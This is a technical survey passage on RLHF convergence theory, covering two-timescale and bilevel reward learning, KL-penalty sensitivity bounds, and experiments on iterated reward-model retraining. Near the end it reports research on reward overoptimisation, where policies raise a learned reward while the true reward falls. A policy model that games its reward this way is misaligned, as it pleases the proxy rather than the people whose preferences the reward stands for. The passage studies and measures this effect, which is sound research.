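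Their central lemma bounds the fast variable by the largest value that the slow one has had so far:

‖u_t‖ ≤ K(1 + max over i ≤ t of ‖v_i‖)

The constant K is finite but differs from run to run. Earlier proofs bounded one variable by the other's value at the same step. Mahadevan and colleagues could not prove that stronger bound for noise with memory, but they show that the weaker bound is enough.

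The proof of the lemma splits the run into stretches over which the fast step sizes add up to roughly the same total. It then divides both variables by the pair's largest size at the start of any stretch so far. If this size grew without limit, the rescaled variables would follow the rescaled fast equation ever more closely. When the fast variable is much larger than the slow one, that equation pulls it back towards a target whose size is at most proportional to the slow variable's, so the pair ends the stretch no larger than it began. Within a single stretch, the pair can grow by at most a fixed factor. The fast variable therefore never becomes much larger than the slow variable's past maximum.

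The proof that both variables stay bounded repeats the argument with stretches based on the slow steps. It divides both variables by the largest size of the pair at any earlier update and shows that the rescaled u stays close to its target. The rescaled slow equation then pulls v towards zero, which contradicts unlimited growth. Once both variables are known to be bounded, the differential equations can be used without rescaling. They show that, with probability one, the distance between u_t and U(v_t) goes to zero and the pair converges to (U(v⋆), v⋆), though the theorem gives no rate.

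A bounded mean square does not guarantee the required boundedness with probability one. Mahadevan and colleagues reject an earlier claim by Chandak and co-authors to have proved the same convergence, because that proof infers boundedness from a bounded mean square. For example, a variable that independently equals √t with probability 1/t at each step t, and 0 otherwise, always has a mean square of 1. But it almost surely exceeds every bound, because the probabilities 1/t have an infinite sum.

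The main conditions are that each of the two differential equations has a single equilibrium that attracts every solution, and that the same holds for its rescaled version, which describes the behavior at very large parameter values. The basic reward update again needs a quadratic penalty to meet the second condition. The policy update meets it by following the natural policy gradient, θ − βω. The ordinary gradient, σ′(ω)(θ − βω), fails because the factor σ′(ω) shrinks it toward zero when ω is large. Neural reward models and policies usually fail the first condition as well, because they tend to have many stationary points.

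### When the data come from the current policy

The theorem assumes one Markov chain with one stationary distribution, and it compares all long-run averages with that distribution. It covers a rater who tires at fixed rates, but as stated it excludes controlled Markov noise, where the transition probabilities depend on θ or ω.

The theorem doesn't cover the echoing raters in the example, even though they react immediately. We could try to remove the dependence on ω by drawing a uniform random number and recording a 1 if it is below σ(1 + cω). The random number doesn't depend on ω, but the label now jumps between 0 and 1 as ω changes, and the theorem requires updates that are Lipschitz in the parameters.

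The usual way of collecting comparisons causes the same difficulty even without any echo, because the policy writes the responses that raters compare, so a change in ω changes which pairs arrive. Mahadevan and colleagues apply their theorem to TDC(λ), which avoids this by estimating how well one policy would do from data that a different, fixed policy produces. A developer can meet the same condition by having raters compare stored responses and keeping the raters away from the policy being trained, but this gives up the benefit of comparing the policy's current responses.

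Karmakar and Bhatnagar's 2018 two-timescale theorem allows controlled Markov noise, but Mahadevan and colleagues note that it assumes bounded parameters. Mahadevan and colleagues' 2021 theorem drops that assumption for hidden states in a bounded space, but it allows only the slow variable to influence the fast one, not the reverse. It therefore doesn't cover a slow policy that trains on a fast learned reward, or a slow reward that trains on the outputs of a fast policy.

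For some learners, the boundedness assumed by the 2018 theorem is easy to guarantee. As before, a penalty of λ keeps the reward gap in the one-pair example within 1/λ. The policy's update is ω_{t+1} = (1 − b_tβ)ω_t + b_tθ_t, so its log-odds never exceed 1/(λβ) if they start below that and b_tβ is at most 1. With λ = 0.01 and β = 0.5, the two bounds are 100 and 200, and only the theorem's other conditions need checking.

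### What the separation costs

*A Tale of Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning with the Tightest Finite-Time Bound* (Dalal, Szörényi and Thoppe, 2019) derives convergence rates for linear updates with martingale-difference noise. With high probability, each variable's error shrinks like the square root of its own step size, up to logarithmic factors. After some finite time, neither rate depends on the other variable's step size. A matching lower bound shows that the rates can't be improved in general.

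With the exponents above, the errors are of order t^(−0.3) for the fast variable and t^(−0.45) for the slow one, which after a million updates gives 0.016 and 0.002. Updating both variables with steps near 1/t could reduce both errors to order 0.001 in the same number of updates. Dalal and colleagues conclude that a practitioner should prefer a single timescale based on the rate alone, and they leave the provable benefits of two timescales as an open question.

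One benefit of using two timescales is that the updates can converge under weaker conditions. *Fast Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Doan, 2024) requires the fast variable to have a strong pull towards its target for each fixed value of the slow one, and the slow variable to have a strong pull once the fast one has settled. The two updates together needn't have such a pull, so standard single-timescale results may not apply. Under these conditions, the best previous bound on the mean squared error of the ordinary nonlinear scheme was of order t^(−2/3), unless the updates met stricter smoothness requirements.

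Doan improves the rate to 1/t by having the learner keep a running average of recent noisy update directions for each variable and move along that average instead of the latest sample. In reward learning, the learner would pool the corrections from several labels before changing the parameters much. After a million updates, the typical error would be of order 0.001 instead of 0.01.

### Which variable should be fast

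When the reward model updates faster than the policy, it always approximately fits the comparisons that the current policy would produce. The policy then slowly improves against a reward that is accurate for its current behaviour. Actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning also update the critic, which estimates how well the policy is doing, faster than the actor, which is the policy itself.

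When the policy updates faster than the reward, it stays close to the best policy for the current reward. The reward then determines, through the policy, which responses people see. Policy steps need only scores from the reward model, so this approach can suit settings where human labels are scarce.

If both learners keep their ordinary updates, the possible limits are the same in either order, because both average update directions must be zero at any limit. But the order can determine whether the learners reach one. Suppose raters tire of the response the policy produces most, so that a reward fitted by squared error moves in the direction 1 − θ − ω. The policy also trains on its own outputs, which reinforces its existing tendencies, and moves in the direction θ + 0.5ω. Both directions are zero at θ = −1 and ω = 2.

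When the reward updates much faster than the policy, θ settles at 1 − ω and the policy follows dω/ds = 1 − 0.5ω, so ω converges to 2. When the policy updates much faster, θ stays almost constant while ω grows exponentially. For small steps in a fixed ratio, the pair converges if the policy's steps are less than twice the size of the reward's, and spirals outwards if they are more than twice the size. A developer who sees the reward and the policy swing more and more widely should therefore try slowing the policy down first.

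### Reward design as the outer problem

Bilevel reinforcement learning treats the fast-policy order as an optimisation problem within another. The inner problem finds the policy π⋆(θ) that earns the most reward under the parameters θ. The outer problem chooses θ to minimise a loss that depends on this policy:

minimise L(θ, π⋆(θ)) over θ, where π⋆(θ) maximises J(θ, π)

Here J is the expected total reward. In RLHF, L is the Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons between responses that π⋆(θ) writes.

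The reward that minimises the outer loss need not be the most accurate one. Suppose raters have a true gap of 1 between two responses, the learned gap is θ, and a bonus for varied behaviour makes the policy's log-odds 2θ. The policy writes both responses in a comparison independently, so they are often identical, and the label is then a coin flip with a loss of 0.693. A more even policy produces fewer identical pairs, which lowers the average loss. The outer optimum is therefore θ ≈ 0.57, with a loss of 0.660, compared with 0.670 at the accurate gap of 1. Discarding identical pairs would remove the effect in this example, but in general the outer loss is lower for policies whose responses are easy to judge. The same distinction between a stable point and an optimal one arises when raters react to the learner.

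To minimise the outer loss, the learner has to know how π⋆(θ) changes with θ, an effect that simple alternating training ignores. The exact formula contains the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, which is impractical for a large policy. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the matrix with a penalty. They keep two policies. One maximises J, and the other, π_w, maximises J minus w times the outer loss, where w is a small weight. The gradient is then approximately

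∇_θ L(θ, π_w) + (1/w)[∇_θ J(θ, π⋆) − ∇_θ J(θ, π_w)]

The bracket compares the reward gradients along the behaviour of the two policies, so it needs only first derivatives and samples.

For example, suppose the outer loss is minus the probability of the first response, θ = 0, and the entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the policy, has weight 1. The optimal policy's log-odds equal θ, so the true gradient is −σ′(0) = −0.25. The second policy has log-odds of w, and the formula gives (0.5 − σ(w))/w, which is −0.231 for w = 1 and −0.2498 for w = 0.1. But with one sample from each policy, the standard deviation of the estimate rises from 0.67 to 7.1, because the learner divides the sampling noise by w. A smaller w reduces the bias but increases the noise, so the learner should update the reward in small steps.

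### Five schedules in a single loop

Zeng and colleagues use a single loop. In each iteration, the algorithm samples one step of behaviour from each policy and updates the reward, each policy and each policy's value estimates, which predict future reward, once. The weight w and the entropy bonus shrink over time. The entropy bonus makes the inner problem easier by giving it a Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, under which the squared gradient is at least proportional to the remaining shortfall in J, so gradient steps can't stall far from the optimum. The constant of proportionality shrinks with the bonus, so the problem becomes harder as it approaches the original one.

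Each schedule is a starting value times t^(−r). The table gives the exponents r and how much of each starting value remains after a million iterations when the entropy bonus decays.

| Quantity | r, decaying entropy | r, fixed entropy | Share left after a million iterations, decaying entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward step | 9/10 | 2/3 | 0.000004 |
| Policy step | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.001 |
| Value step | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.001 |
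| Penalty weight w | 3/20 | 1/6 | 0.13 |
| Entropy weight | 1/20 | 0 | 0.50 |

Zeng and colleagues call this a five-time-scale analysis, but the policy and value step sizes have the same decay exponent, so they differ only in their starting values. The entropy weight decays very slowly, taking a million iterations to halve and 10²⁰ to fall to a tenth of its starting value.

Let δ be the target for the squared norm of the outer gradient. The algorithm needs on the order of δ^(−10) samples for the original problem and δ^(−3) with a fixed entropy bonus. Halving δ multiplies the samples by 1,024 without the bonus and by 8 with it. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, δ = 0.1 corresponds to ten billion iterations without the bonus and a thousand with it. Each iteration also draws a fresh sample for the outer loss, which in RLHF means a new human comparison.

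This was the first finite-sample guarantee for the unregularised problem, but it is weak. It bounds the smallest expected gradient among all iterations so far, rather than the gradient at the last one, and a small gradient doesn't guarantee a good reward. The theorem also assumes that the matrix of second derivatives of J is invertible at every policy, even without the entropy bonus. This assumption fails with only two responses. If their reward gap is θ, J is θσ(ω) plus a constant, and its second derivative is zero at ω = 0, where the policy chooses each response half the time.

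The proof doesn't cover noise that is correlated over time either. Algorithm 1 follows continuous trajectories, whose distribution depends on the changing policies. In the appendix, Zeng and colleagues replace these trajectories with independent draws from each current policy's stationary distribution, and they state that Markov sampling would add only a logarithmic factor. The theorem also assumes that the samples for the outer loss are independent and give unbiased gradients, so it doesn't cover tired or biased raters.

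### Happy tweets and a grid

Zeng and colleagues tested the algorithm by training a small language model to write tweets with positive sentiment. A rule-based sentiment analyser replaced the human raters. It scored each text from −1 to 1, and the text with the higher score won the comparison. Both the reward model and the language model were four-layer transformers.

The algorithm reached clearly better sentiment than two alternatives. One alternated between reward and policy updates after every comparison. The other resembled standard RLHF, with the reward model frozen while the policy trained. Zeng and colleagues attribute the gap to their algorithm accounting for how the policy responds to the reward. They plot the results as curves but give no table of final scores.

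The experiment provides little evidence about convergence with human labels. The analyser is perfectly consistent, so there is no label noise to average out. As with unanimous raters, this consistency means the Bradley–Terry fit has no finite limit if the reward model can rank every pair correctly. The researchers set the entropy weight to zero throughout, so the experiment doesn't test the decaying schedule that their main theorem depends on.

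That test comes from a second experiment, in which the reward places a goal on a 10-by-10 grid and the policy learns to walk there. The grid is small enough to compute the outer loss exactly. With a large fixed entropy bonus, the algorithm stayed far from the optimum. A small fixed bonus brought it closer, but a decaying bonus worked best. The single-loop algorithm also learned faster than a version that nearly solved the inner problem before each reward update.

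### Nested loops

Most other algorithms with guarantees for this problem use nested loops. In *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025) train two policies in the inner loop, much like those of Zeng and colleagues, and then update the reward once in the outer loop. Their theory allows continuous sets of situations and actions, whereas the theorems of Zeng and colleagues cover finite ones. The squared bias of the penalty is of order w², and the sampling error is of order 1/(w²n) with n samples per batch. Reducing both to order δ requires w² of order δ and batches of order δ^(−2). With 1/δ outer steps and a short inner loop, the total number of samples is of order δ^(−3).

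Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, eliminate the penalty and its trade-off. With a fixed entropy bonus, the best policy has a known form: each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value divided by the entropy weight. Differentiating this formula shows directly how the policy responds to the reward. Batches of order 1/δ are then enough, and the total number of samples falls to order δ^(−2). For δ = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 samples instead of a million. If the policy network can't represent the best policy, more samples don't remove the resulting error. The formula also divides by the entropy weight, so the method doesn't extend to the original problem simply by letting the weight go to zero.

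Both methods assume a PL condition for the inner problem. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) drops this assumption and allows several optimal policies and a constraint on the policy, such as a safety budget. It defines the outer loss using the policy that a particular training procedure returns, rather than an ideal policy that no procedure reaches. The remaining difficulty is differentiating the whole training run with respect to the reward parameters.

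One solution is to randomise the reward. If a reward r lies between −1 and 1, the training procedure receives +2 with probability ½ + r/4 and −2 otherwise. For r = 0.5, these probabilities are 0.625 and 0.375, and the mean is still 0.5. The reward parameters then affect training only through known probabilities, which the learner can differentiate without tracing the effect of each update on the next. Randomising adds noise, and the total number of samples is of order δ^(−8) when the inner and outer problems have the same accuracy target.

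| Method | Loop | Inner problem | Samples | Effect of halving δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, decaying entropy | Single | Original | δ^(−10) | 1,024 times as many |
| Zeng and colleagues, fixed entropy | Single | Entropy-regularised | δ^(−3) | 8 times |
| Gaur and colleagues | Nested | PL condition | δ^(−3) | 8 times |
| Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal | Nested | Entropy-regularised, PL condition | δ^(−2) | 4 times |
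| Saxena and Aggarwal | Nested | Constrained, no PL condition | δ^(−8) | 256 times |

The methods in the table solve different problems, and the last one uses a different measure of accuracy, so comparing their exponents doesn't show which is better. When labels arrive as a stream, the loop structure may matter more than the exponent. In the nested methods, a developer has to choose the target error δ in advance, because it sets the batch sizes and the length of the inner loop. Running the algorithm for longer doesn't reduce the error below δ. The bound for the single-loop method keeps falling as labels arrive.

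## Checking a language-model pipeline against the conditions

RLHF pipelines for language models break several of the conditions behind the convergence theorems. A linear reward head on frozen features can meet most of the conditions on the reward update. If developers fine-tune the whole reward model, the theorems guarantee at best convergence to a point where the gradient is small. The sensitivity condition fails by the widest margin. With illustrative constants, it requires a KL weight near 100, while one recent study used 0.0001. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a pipeline that fails them may still converge.

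Three recent experiments update the reward model on different schedules. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to streaming, because it updates a nine-billion-parameter reward model and the policy after every 64 choices. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* uses four rounds. Each round collects new comparisons, retrains the reward model from the same starting checkpoint, and then trains the policy for 6,000 steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm). *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) runs 500 iterations and trains only the head of the reward model. All three experiments use another model in place of human raters.

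| Condition | Linear head, frozen features | Full fine-tuning | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique minimum of the reward loss | Met with a quadratic penalty | Not met | Different network weights can give the same reward |
| Bounded parameters | Met with a penalty or projection | Met with bounded steps and weight decay | The pull towards zero eventually outweighs any single step |
| Shrinking steps | Can be met | Met within a round, not across rounds | Schedules restart when a new round begins |
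| Separated timescales | Can be met | Can be met, but usually isn't | Reward and policy update in a fixed ratio, or each trains for a long time in turn |
| Rater process that mixes | Unknown | Unknown | The experiments simulate raters, and real instructions change |
| Low sensitivity | Not met at ordinary KL weights | Not met | A small reward change can move the policy a long way |
| Enough rounds for a limit to matter | Depends on the pipeline | Depends on the pipeline | The experiments range from four rounds to about 3,000 updates |

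### Training the head or the whole network

The linear theory of Li and colleagues requires a fixed feature map φ. It also requires the parameter vector to have length at most B and entries that sum to zero. If the features of every response add up to the same total, adding the same constant to every parameter doesn't affect comparisons, and the zero-sum requirement removes this ambiguity. With φ fixed, the reward loss is convex in the head's weights, and a quadratic penalty gives it a single minimum. The results on fresh noise, tired raters and constant steps then apply, although the non-linearity coefficient κ can make their constants very large.

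Training more than one layer destroys this structure. In the smallest such network, the reward is w₁w₂x for a single feature x. The weights (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−1, −1) give identical rewards, so no amount of data can distinguish them. At (0, 0) the gradient is zero for every label, even though the model predicts 50% for every pair. A theorem that guarantees only a small gradient therefore doesn't rule out this useless point. Gauthier and colleagues assume a strongly convex reward loss in their theory but acknowledge that large neural reward models don't have one globally.

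For such models, Li and Wai's bound on the squared gradient includes a term that more labels don't remove. We can take this term to be proportional to the largest squared length of E[ℓ ∇log p], the part of the gradient that arises because the data depend on the learner. If the policy is optimal under a KL penalty, the gradient of log p with respect to the reward parameters is proportional to 1/β, so the bound on this term grows like 1/β². Lowering β from 1 to 0.0001 multiplies that bound by 100 million. The stationarity guarantee for full fine-tuning with a weak KL penalty is therefore too loose to be useful.

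A linear head doesn't help if the layers beneath it keep changing. Asghari and colleagues use a linear head in three of their four algorithms, but they also train the backbone, so the head's input features change. Their fourth algorithm adds 100 pairs of small networks to estimate uncertainty. One network in each pair learns while the backbone stays frozen, but the main reward update changes the backbone again for the next batch.

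Gauthier and colleagues freeze the backbone in their language-model test to save computation. If the head is a single linear layer, the reward loss is then convex, which makes convergence easier to prove. But freezing also makes a wrong limit more likely, because the reward can express only what the features already encode. In their small-scale experiments, repeated training was particularly likely to go wrong when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true utility.

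### Optimisers and step sizes

The theorems describe plain gradient steps, but practitioners usually use an adaptive optimiser. Asghari and colleagues sum the gradients over a batch, clip the result to a maximum length and pass it to AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients. AdamW can also shrink every parameter slightly at each step (weight decay). Because its steps are bounded, any positive weight decay keeps the parameters bounded by the same inequality as for the regularised reward update, though the bound can be very loose. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, notes that a Bradley–Terry reward model has no fixed output range and describes reshaping the rewards before training on them.

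Clipping can also move the limit. Suppose raters prefer the first response in one pair 70% of the time, and the learner clips each single-label gradient at 0.5. Near the correct limit of θ = 0.847, a vote for the first response produces a gradient of 0.3, which is unchanged, but a vote for the second produces 0.7, which is clipped to 0.5. The updates balance when 0.7(1 − σ(θ)) = 0.3 × 0.5, so σ(θ) = 0.786 and the limit moves to θ ≈ 1.30. Summing 64 labels before clipping makes the noise nearly symmetric, so the shift is much smaller in practice. It could still matter when batches are small and objections are rare but strong.

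Step sizes often shrink within a round. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, the policy's learning rate falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ along a cosine curve, and each round begins a new policy run. If such rounds continued forever, the step sizes would have an infinite sum, as Robbins and Monro require, but the sum of their squares would also be infinite, which violates the requirement that it be finite. The long-run behaviour would resemble that of a constant step size, which at best keeps the parameters near a limit.

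### Timescales

The online algorithm of Asghari and colleagues makes one reward update and then two policy updates for each batch of choices. The ratio between the two is therefore fixed, whereas a two-timescale theorem needs a ratio that shrinks to zero. A fixed ratio can still work if the policy's steps are small enough, as in the earlier example with spiralling updates.

Updating the reward first doesn't separate the timescales either. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a reward model that writes critiques and a second model that scores them. In each iteration, the scoring model updates first, on fresh human critiques, and then scores the reward model's critiques. The scores are more current than those of a frozen scorer, but one update may not bring the scorer close to its limit.

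Gauthier and colleagues point out that the timescales separate if the reward model trains close to convergence between policy updates and the policy moves little in the meantime. In the four-round study, the policy takes 6,000 steps before the reward model sees new data, so neither learner is slow. The scheme is closer to two players taking turns making their best reply.

### Raters and rounds

Simulated raters satisfy the noise conditions by construction. Asghari and colleagues use a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro to compute a Bradley–Terry probability, then draw each label at random with that probability. Fatigue and familiarity with the policy don't affect these labels, so the experiment can't show whether the method still works when human raters' memory influences their feedback.

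Ordinary rater fatigue should satisfy the mixing condition because people recover, but a change of instructions doesn't, because the old behaviour never returns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes production RLHF as an ongoing process in which developers keep revising the preference data, evaluation prompts, safety policies and reward models. Such pipelines run for more rounds than a single experiment, so their updates can get closer to a limit. But each new safety policy changes the mean field, and with it the target of the updates, so a theorem about a fixed zero applies only between revisions.

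The number of rounds also determines whether a limit is worth calculating. The 200,000 training choices in the experiment by Asghari and colleagues make 3,125 batches. Their periodic alternative retrains after every 400 batches, so the same data allow only seven complete retraining rounds. If the standard theory of retraining applies, each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most Lε/μ. After four rounds, at most about 6% of the initial distance remains if Lε/μ is 0.5, but as much as 66% can remain if it is 0.9. In the latter case, the starting point may matter more than the limit.

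### How far a reward change moves the policy

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) summarises the standard requirement: the data must react weakly to the parameters compared with the curvature of the loss. For RLHF we can calculate the reaction. Given a reward r, the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

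where y is now a response, x is the prompt, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reward of every response changes by at most Δ.

1. The weight π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) of each response changes by a factor between exp(−Δ/β) and exp(Δ/β).
2. The odds of any set of responses are the total weight inside the set divided by the total weight outside. They change by a factor of at most exp(2Δ/β), so the log-odds change by at most 2Δ/β.
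3. The slope of the logistic function never exceeds ¼, so the probability of the set changes by at most ¼ × 2Δ/β.

The total variation distance between the old and new policies is therefore at most Δ/(2β). With two equally likely responses, the distance nearly reaches this bound if one reward rises by a small Δ and the other falls by Δ.

To bound the sensitivity ε, we assume that any two responses are at most 1 apart, which makes the Wasserstein distance no larger than the total variation distance, and that a unit change in θ changes each reward by at most 1. The distribution of one response then has a sensitivity of at most 1/(2β). The policy generates both responses in a comparison, which doubles the bound to 1/β. We can average the loss over the rater's answer, so that only the distribution of responses changes with θ.

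Li and Wai's theorem requires ε < μ/L. With μ = 0.01 from a quadratic penalty and L = 1, the bound guarantees this condition only if β exceeds 100. If a fixed reference policy generates one of the two responses, as in the pairwise theory of Gauthier and colleagues, a β of 50 is enough.

| KL weight β | Bound on sensitivity, 1/β | Policy's chance of the better response at a reward gap of 1 | Reward gap at which this chance is 99% |
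|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 50.25% | 460 |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.46 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | practically 100% | 0.00046 |

The last two columns assume that the reference policy assigns both responses equal probability. The bottom row uses the default KL weight from *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, which is a million times smaller than the condition requires. In a toy experiment with continuous actions, Gauthier and colleagues use a quadratic penalty as the counterpart of a KL penalty, and its weight of 0.02 is 5,000 times too small. These comparisons depend on the scale of the reward, because halving every reward has the same effect on the policy as doubling β.

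A KL weight of 100 is impractical. At a reward gap of 5, 99.3% of raters prefer the better response, but the policy would produce it only 51% of the time. Raising the reward model's penalty to μ = 1 lowers the required KL weight to about 1, but it also shrinks the learned reward gap too much. If the raters' reward gap on a single pair is 1, the learned gap is 0.185.

### When the optimal policy jumps

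No finite sensitivity bound exists without a penalty on the policy. Xu (2025) proves this in *The Policy Cliff* by studying the map from a reward function to its optimal policy. The value of each action changes smoothly with the reward, but the set of best actions can shrink suddenly. If two responses tie for the highest value, an arbitrarily small bonus for one makes it the only best response. A deterministic policy that had chosen the other response then switches to it.

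Randomising between tied responses doesn't remove the jump. If m responses tie and the policy picks each with probability 1/m, the bonus raises the probability of one of them to 1. The total variation distance between the old and new policies is (m − 1)/m, which is at least ½ and is 0.9 for ten tied phrasings. Exact ties may be rare in a learned reward, but near-ties cause almost the same problem. If the rewards of two phrasings differ by one millionth, a change of two millionths can reverse the choice.

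Xu also proves that an entropy bonus of weight α removes the jumps, so the policy moves by at most Δ/(2α(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor. If we treat a whole response as one action, γ is zero, and the same bound holds for a KL penalty with β in place of α, because the penalty only adds a fixed term, β log π_ref, to each score. With β = 0.1, changing rewards by 0.001 moves the policy by at most half a percentage point. The smoother policy earns less reward because it sometimes chooses lower-scoring responses.

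In its appendix, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* considers whether a convergence theorem for retraining applies to reward models. The theorem guarantees convergence at a geometric rate to a unique stable reward model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data's sensitivity to changes in the reward is bounded. The data come from a policy that PPO has optimised for the reward. A small change in the reward can produce a very different optimal policy, so the paper concludes that this sensitivity generally has no bound and that geometric convergence isn't guaranteed.

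The appendix gives a short argument rather than a proof, and its claim is too strong for an exact optimum with a KL penalty. For such an optimum, the calculation above bounds the total variation distance by Δ/(2β), which is 5,000Δ at β = 0.0001. That distance can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once rewards change by more than 0.0002, and the appendix's practical conclusion still holds. The trained policy may also change less than the exact optimum, since PPO stops after a finite number of steps.

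### Failing the condition without diverging

A policy's reaction is harmless if the reward model can represent the raters' preferences. If the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, for example, the policy affects only which pairs they see. The earlier argument for adaptive queries then applies, and the updates converge at any KL weight if the comparisons keep covering the relevant features.

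Trouble starts when no single reward fits all the responses the policy might write. Suppose the reward model has one feature, length. Raters prefer the longer of two short answers 70% of the time, but the longer of two long answers only 30% of the time. Let θ be the reward per unit of length, and let the policy write pairs of long answers with probability σ(θ/β). The longer answer in a pair then wins with average probability

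0.7 − 0.4σ(θ/β)

The only stable point is θ = 0, where the policy writes short and long answers equally often. If the developer starts with short answers and fits the reward only to the newest round, the first fit is θ ≈ 0.85. At β = 0.1 the policy then writes almost only long answers, so the next fit is about −0.85, and the fits keep alternating between these two values.

This retraining loop converges if β is above 0.4. With a penalty of 0.01 on the reward, the sufficient condition requires β above 10, about 25 times the value needed. A streaming learner can converge even where retraining fails, because its mean field, 0.7 − 0.4σ(θ/β) − σ(θ), always points towards zero. Near zero, the average update is stable if the step size is below 2/(0.25 + 0.1/β), assuming the policy adjusts fully after every label. This limit is 1.6 at β = 0.1 and 0.002 at β = 0.0001. A weak KL penalty therefore requires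 smaller reward steps here, but doesn't rule out convergence.

Keeping old data also helps. If the developer fits the reward to all rounds together, the k-th round has a weight of 1/k, which recreates a Robbins–Monro schedule at the level of rounds. At β = 0.1 the first fit is again 0.85, but the second is within 0.001 of zero, and later fits stay there if we ignore sampling noise. The limit still describes the raters poorly, because they seem to like answers of medium length and a fit of zero means that length doesn't matter.

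Farina and Perdomo's mixtures of past models need no sensitivity condition, as Mandal notes, but they need a low-regret learner. A linear head with projection and suitable step sizes meets this requirement, but a fully fine-tuned network has no comparable regret guarantee.

### Making the policy react more smoothly

A stronger KL penalty is the most direct remedy, but its effect over many rounds depends on the reference policy. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the log-odds between two responses grow each round by the reward gap divided by the penalty weight β. Running k rounds on the same reward is therefore equivalent to running one round with a weight of β/k, so a weight of 100 acts like 0.1 after 1,000 rounds. Asghari and colleagues use a related method that pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own past parameters. This slows the policy's movement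 without limiting how far it can eventually go.

Early stopping has a similar effect to a KL penalty. In the earlier two-response example, the policy's log-odds ω move in the direction θ − βω. After N steps of size b from ω = 0, they equal

ω = (θ/β)(1 − (1 − bβ)^N)

If bNβ is small, this is about bNθ, so the policy responds as if the KL weight were 1/(bN). With β = 0.0001, a thousand steps of 0.001 give an effective weight of about 1, or 10,000 times β. These steps are measured in log-odds, so they don't correspond directly to a neural network's learning rate. The calculation also assumes that the policy returns to its starting point each round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* stresses early stopping for pipelines that carry the policy over from one round to the next, because an overoptimised policy is hard to recover.

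Small policy steps limit how much the data can change before the reward model is trained on them. PPO removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, 20% in the four-round study, relative to the policy that generated the batch. The limit applies to one batch at a time, so thirteen successive increases of 20% would multiply a probability more than tenfold. Gauthier and colleagues instead generate eight candidates, pick the one with the highest score and train the policy slightly towards it. If the policy is choosing between two equally likely responses, the higher-scoring one is selected 99.6% of the time, however small the difference in score. The low learning rate keeps the policy itself from immediately shifting that far.

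Experience with language models suggests that these measures help, though it doesn't show convergence. Asghari and colleagues report that the performance of earlier online algorithms collapsed after some number of batches, and that a lower learning rate delayed the collapse but somewhat reduced performance. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that a KL penalty was effective when training collapsed early. A set of stabilising techniques extended stable training from 350 steps to 950 with a seven-billion-parameter reward model, but training with a 72-billion-parameter reward model was already stable without them.

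## What repeated rounds of reward training have shown

Retraining a reward model on the policy's newest responses brings it closer to the reward behind the labels. But the gains level off within a few rounds, and some pipelines settle on a poor policy. The three studies that test the theory most closely are simulations without human labels, so they cover the loop between reward and policy but not the effects of tired, biased or reactive raters.

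*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* collects new labels in every round. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) keeps the old labels and reweights them to match the current policy. Gauthier and colleagues study how the policy's choices shape the next reward model.

| Study | Policy | Rounds | Source of labels |
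|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* | Pythia, 410 million parameters | 4 | A reward model with 7 billion parameters |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Pythia and Qwen2.5, 1 to 6.9 billion parameters | 2 to 5 | A reward model with 8 billion parameters, or GPT-4.1 nano in one test |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 500 short iterations | A frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B |

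### Four rounds with new labels

In each round of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a "gold" reward model that stood in for human raters labelled them. A much smaller reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, learned from the labels. The gold model can score any response, so the researchers could compare learned and true reward throughout. They varied three things between rounds:

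- **Data carried over.** The reward model trained on the newest labels only, on all labels so far, or on an equal sample from each round that kept the total constant.
- **Reward models combined.** The policy trained on the newest reward model, on the mean or the minimum of all rounds' scores, or on a single model with averaged weights.
- **Policy restarts.** Each round started from the original policy, from the last round's policy, or from a point in between.

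In the first round, the policy overoptimised, raising the learned reward while the true reward (the gold score) fell. The gold score dropped below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original policy passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original kept positive gold scores at the same KL divergence, however the researchers combined the data. The gap between average learned and gold scores had narrowed, but gains shrank after the third round for most methods. Some overoptimisation remained under every design.

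Training on all the labels worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. This is partly because there were more labels: the fourth reward model had four times as many as the first. But reward models trained only on the newest labels also did much better than the first-round model, which had the same number of labels, so fresh responses help too.

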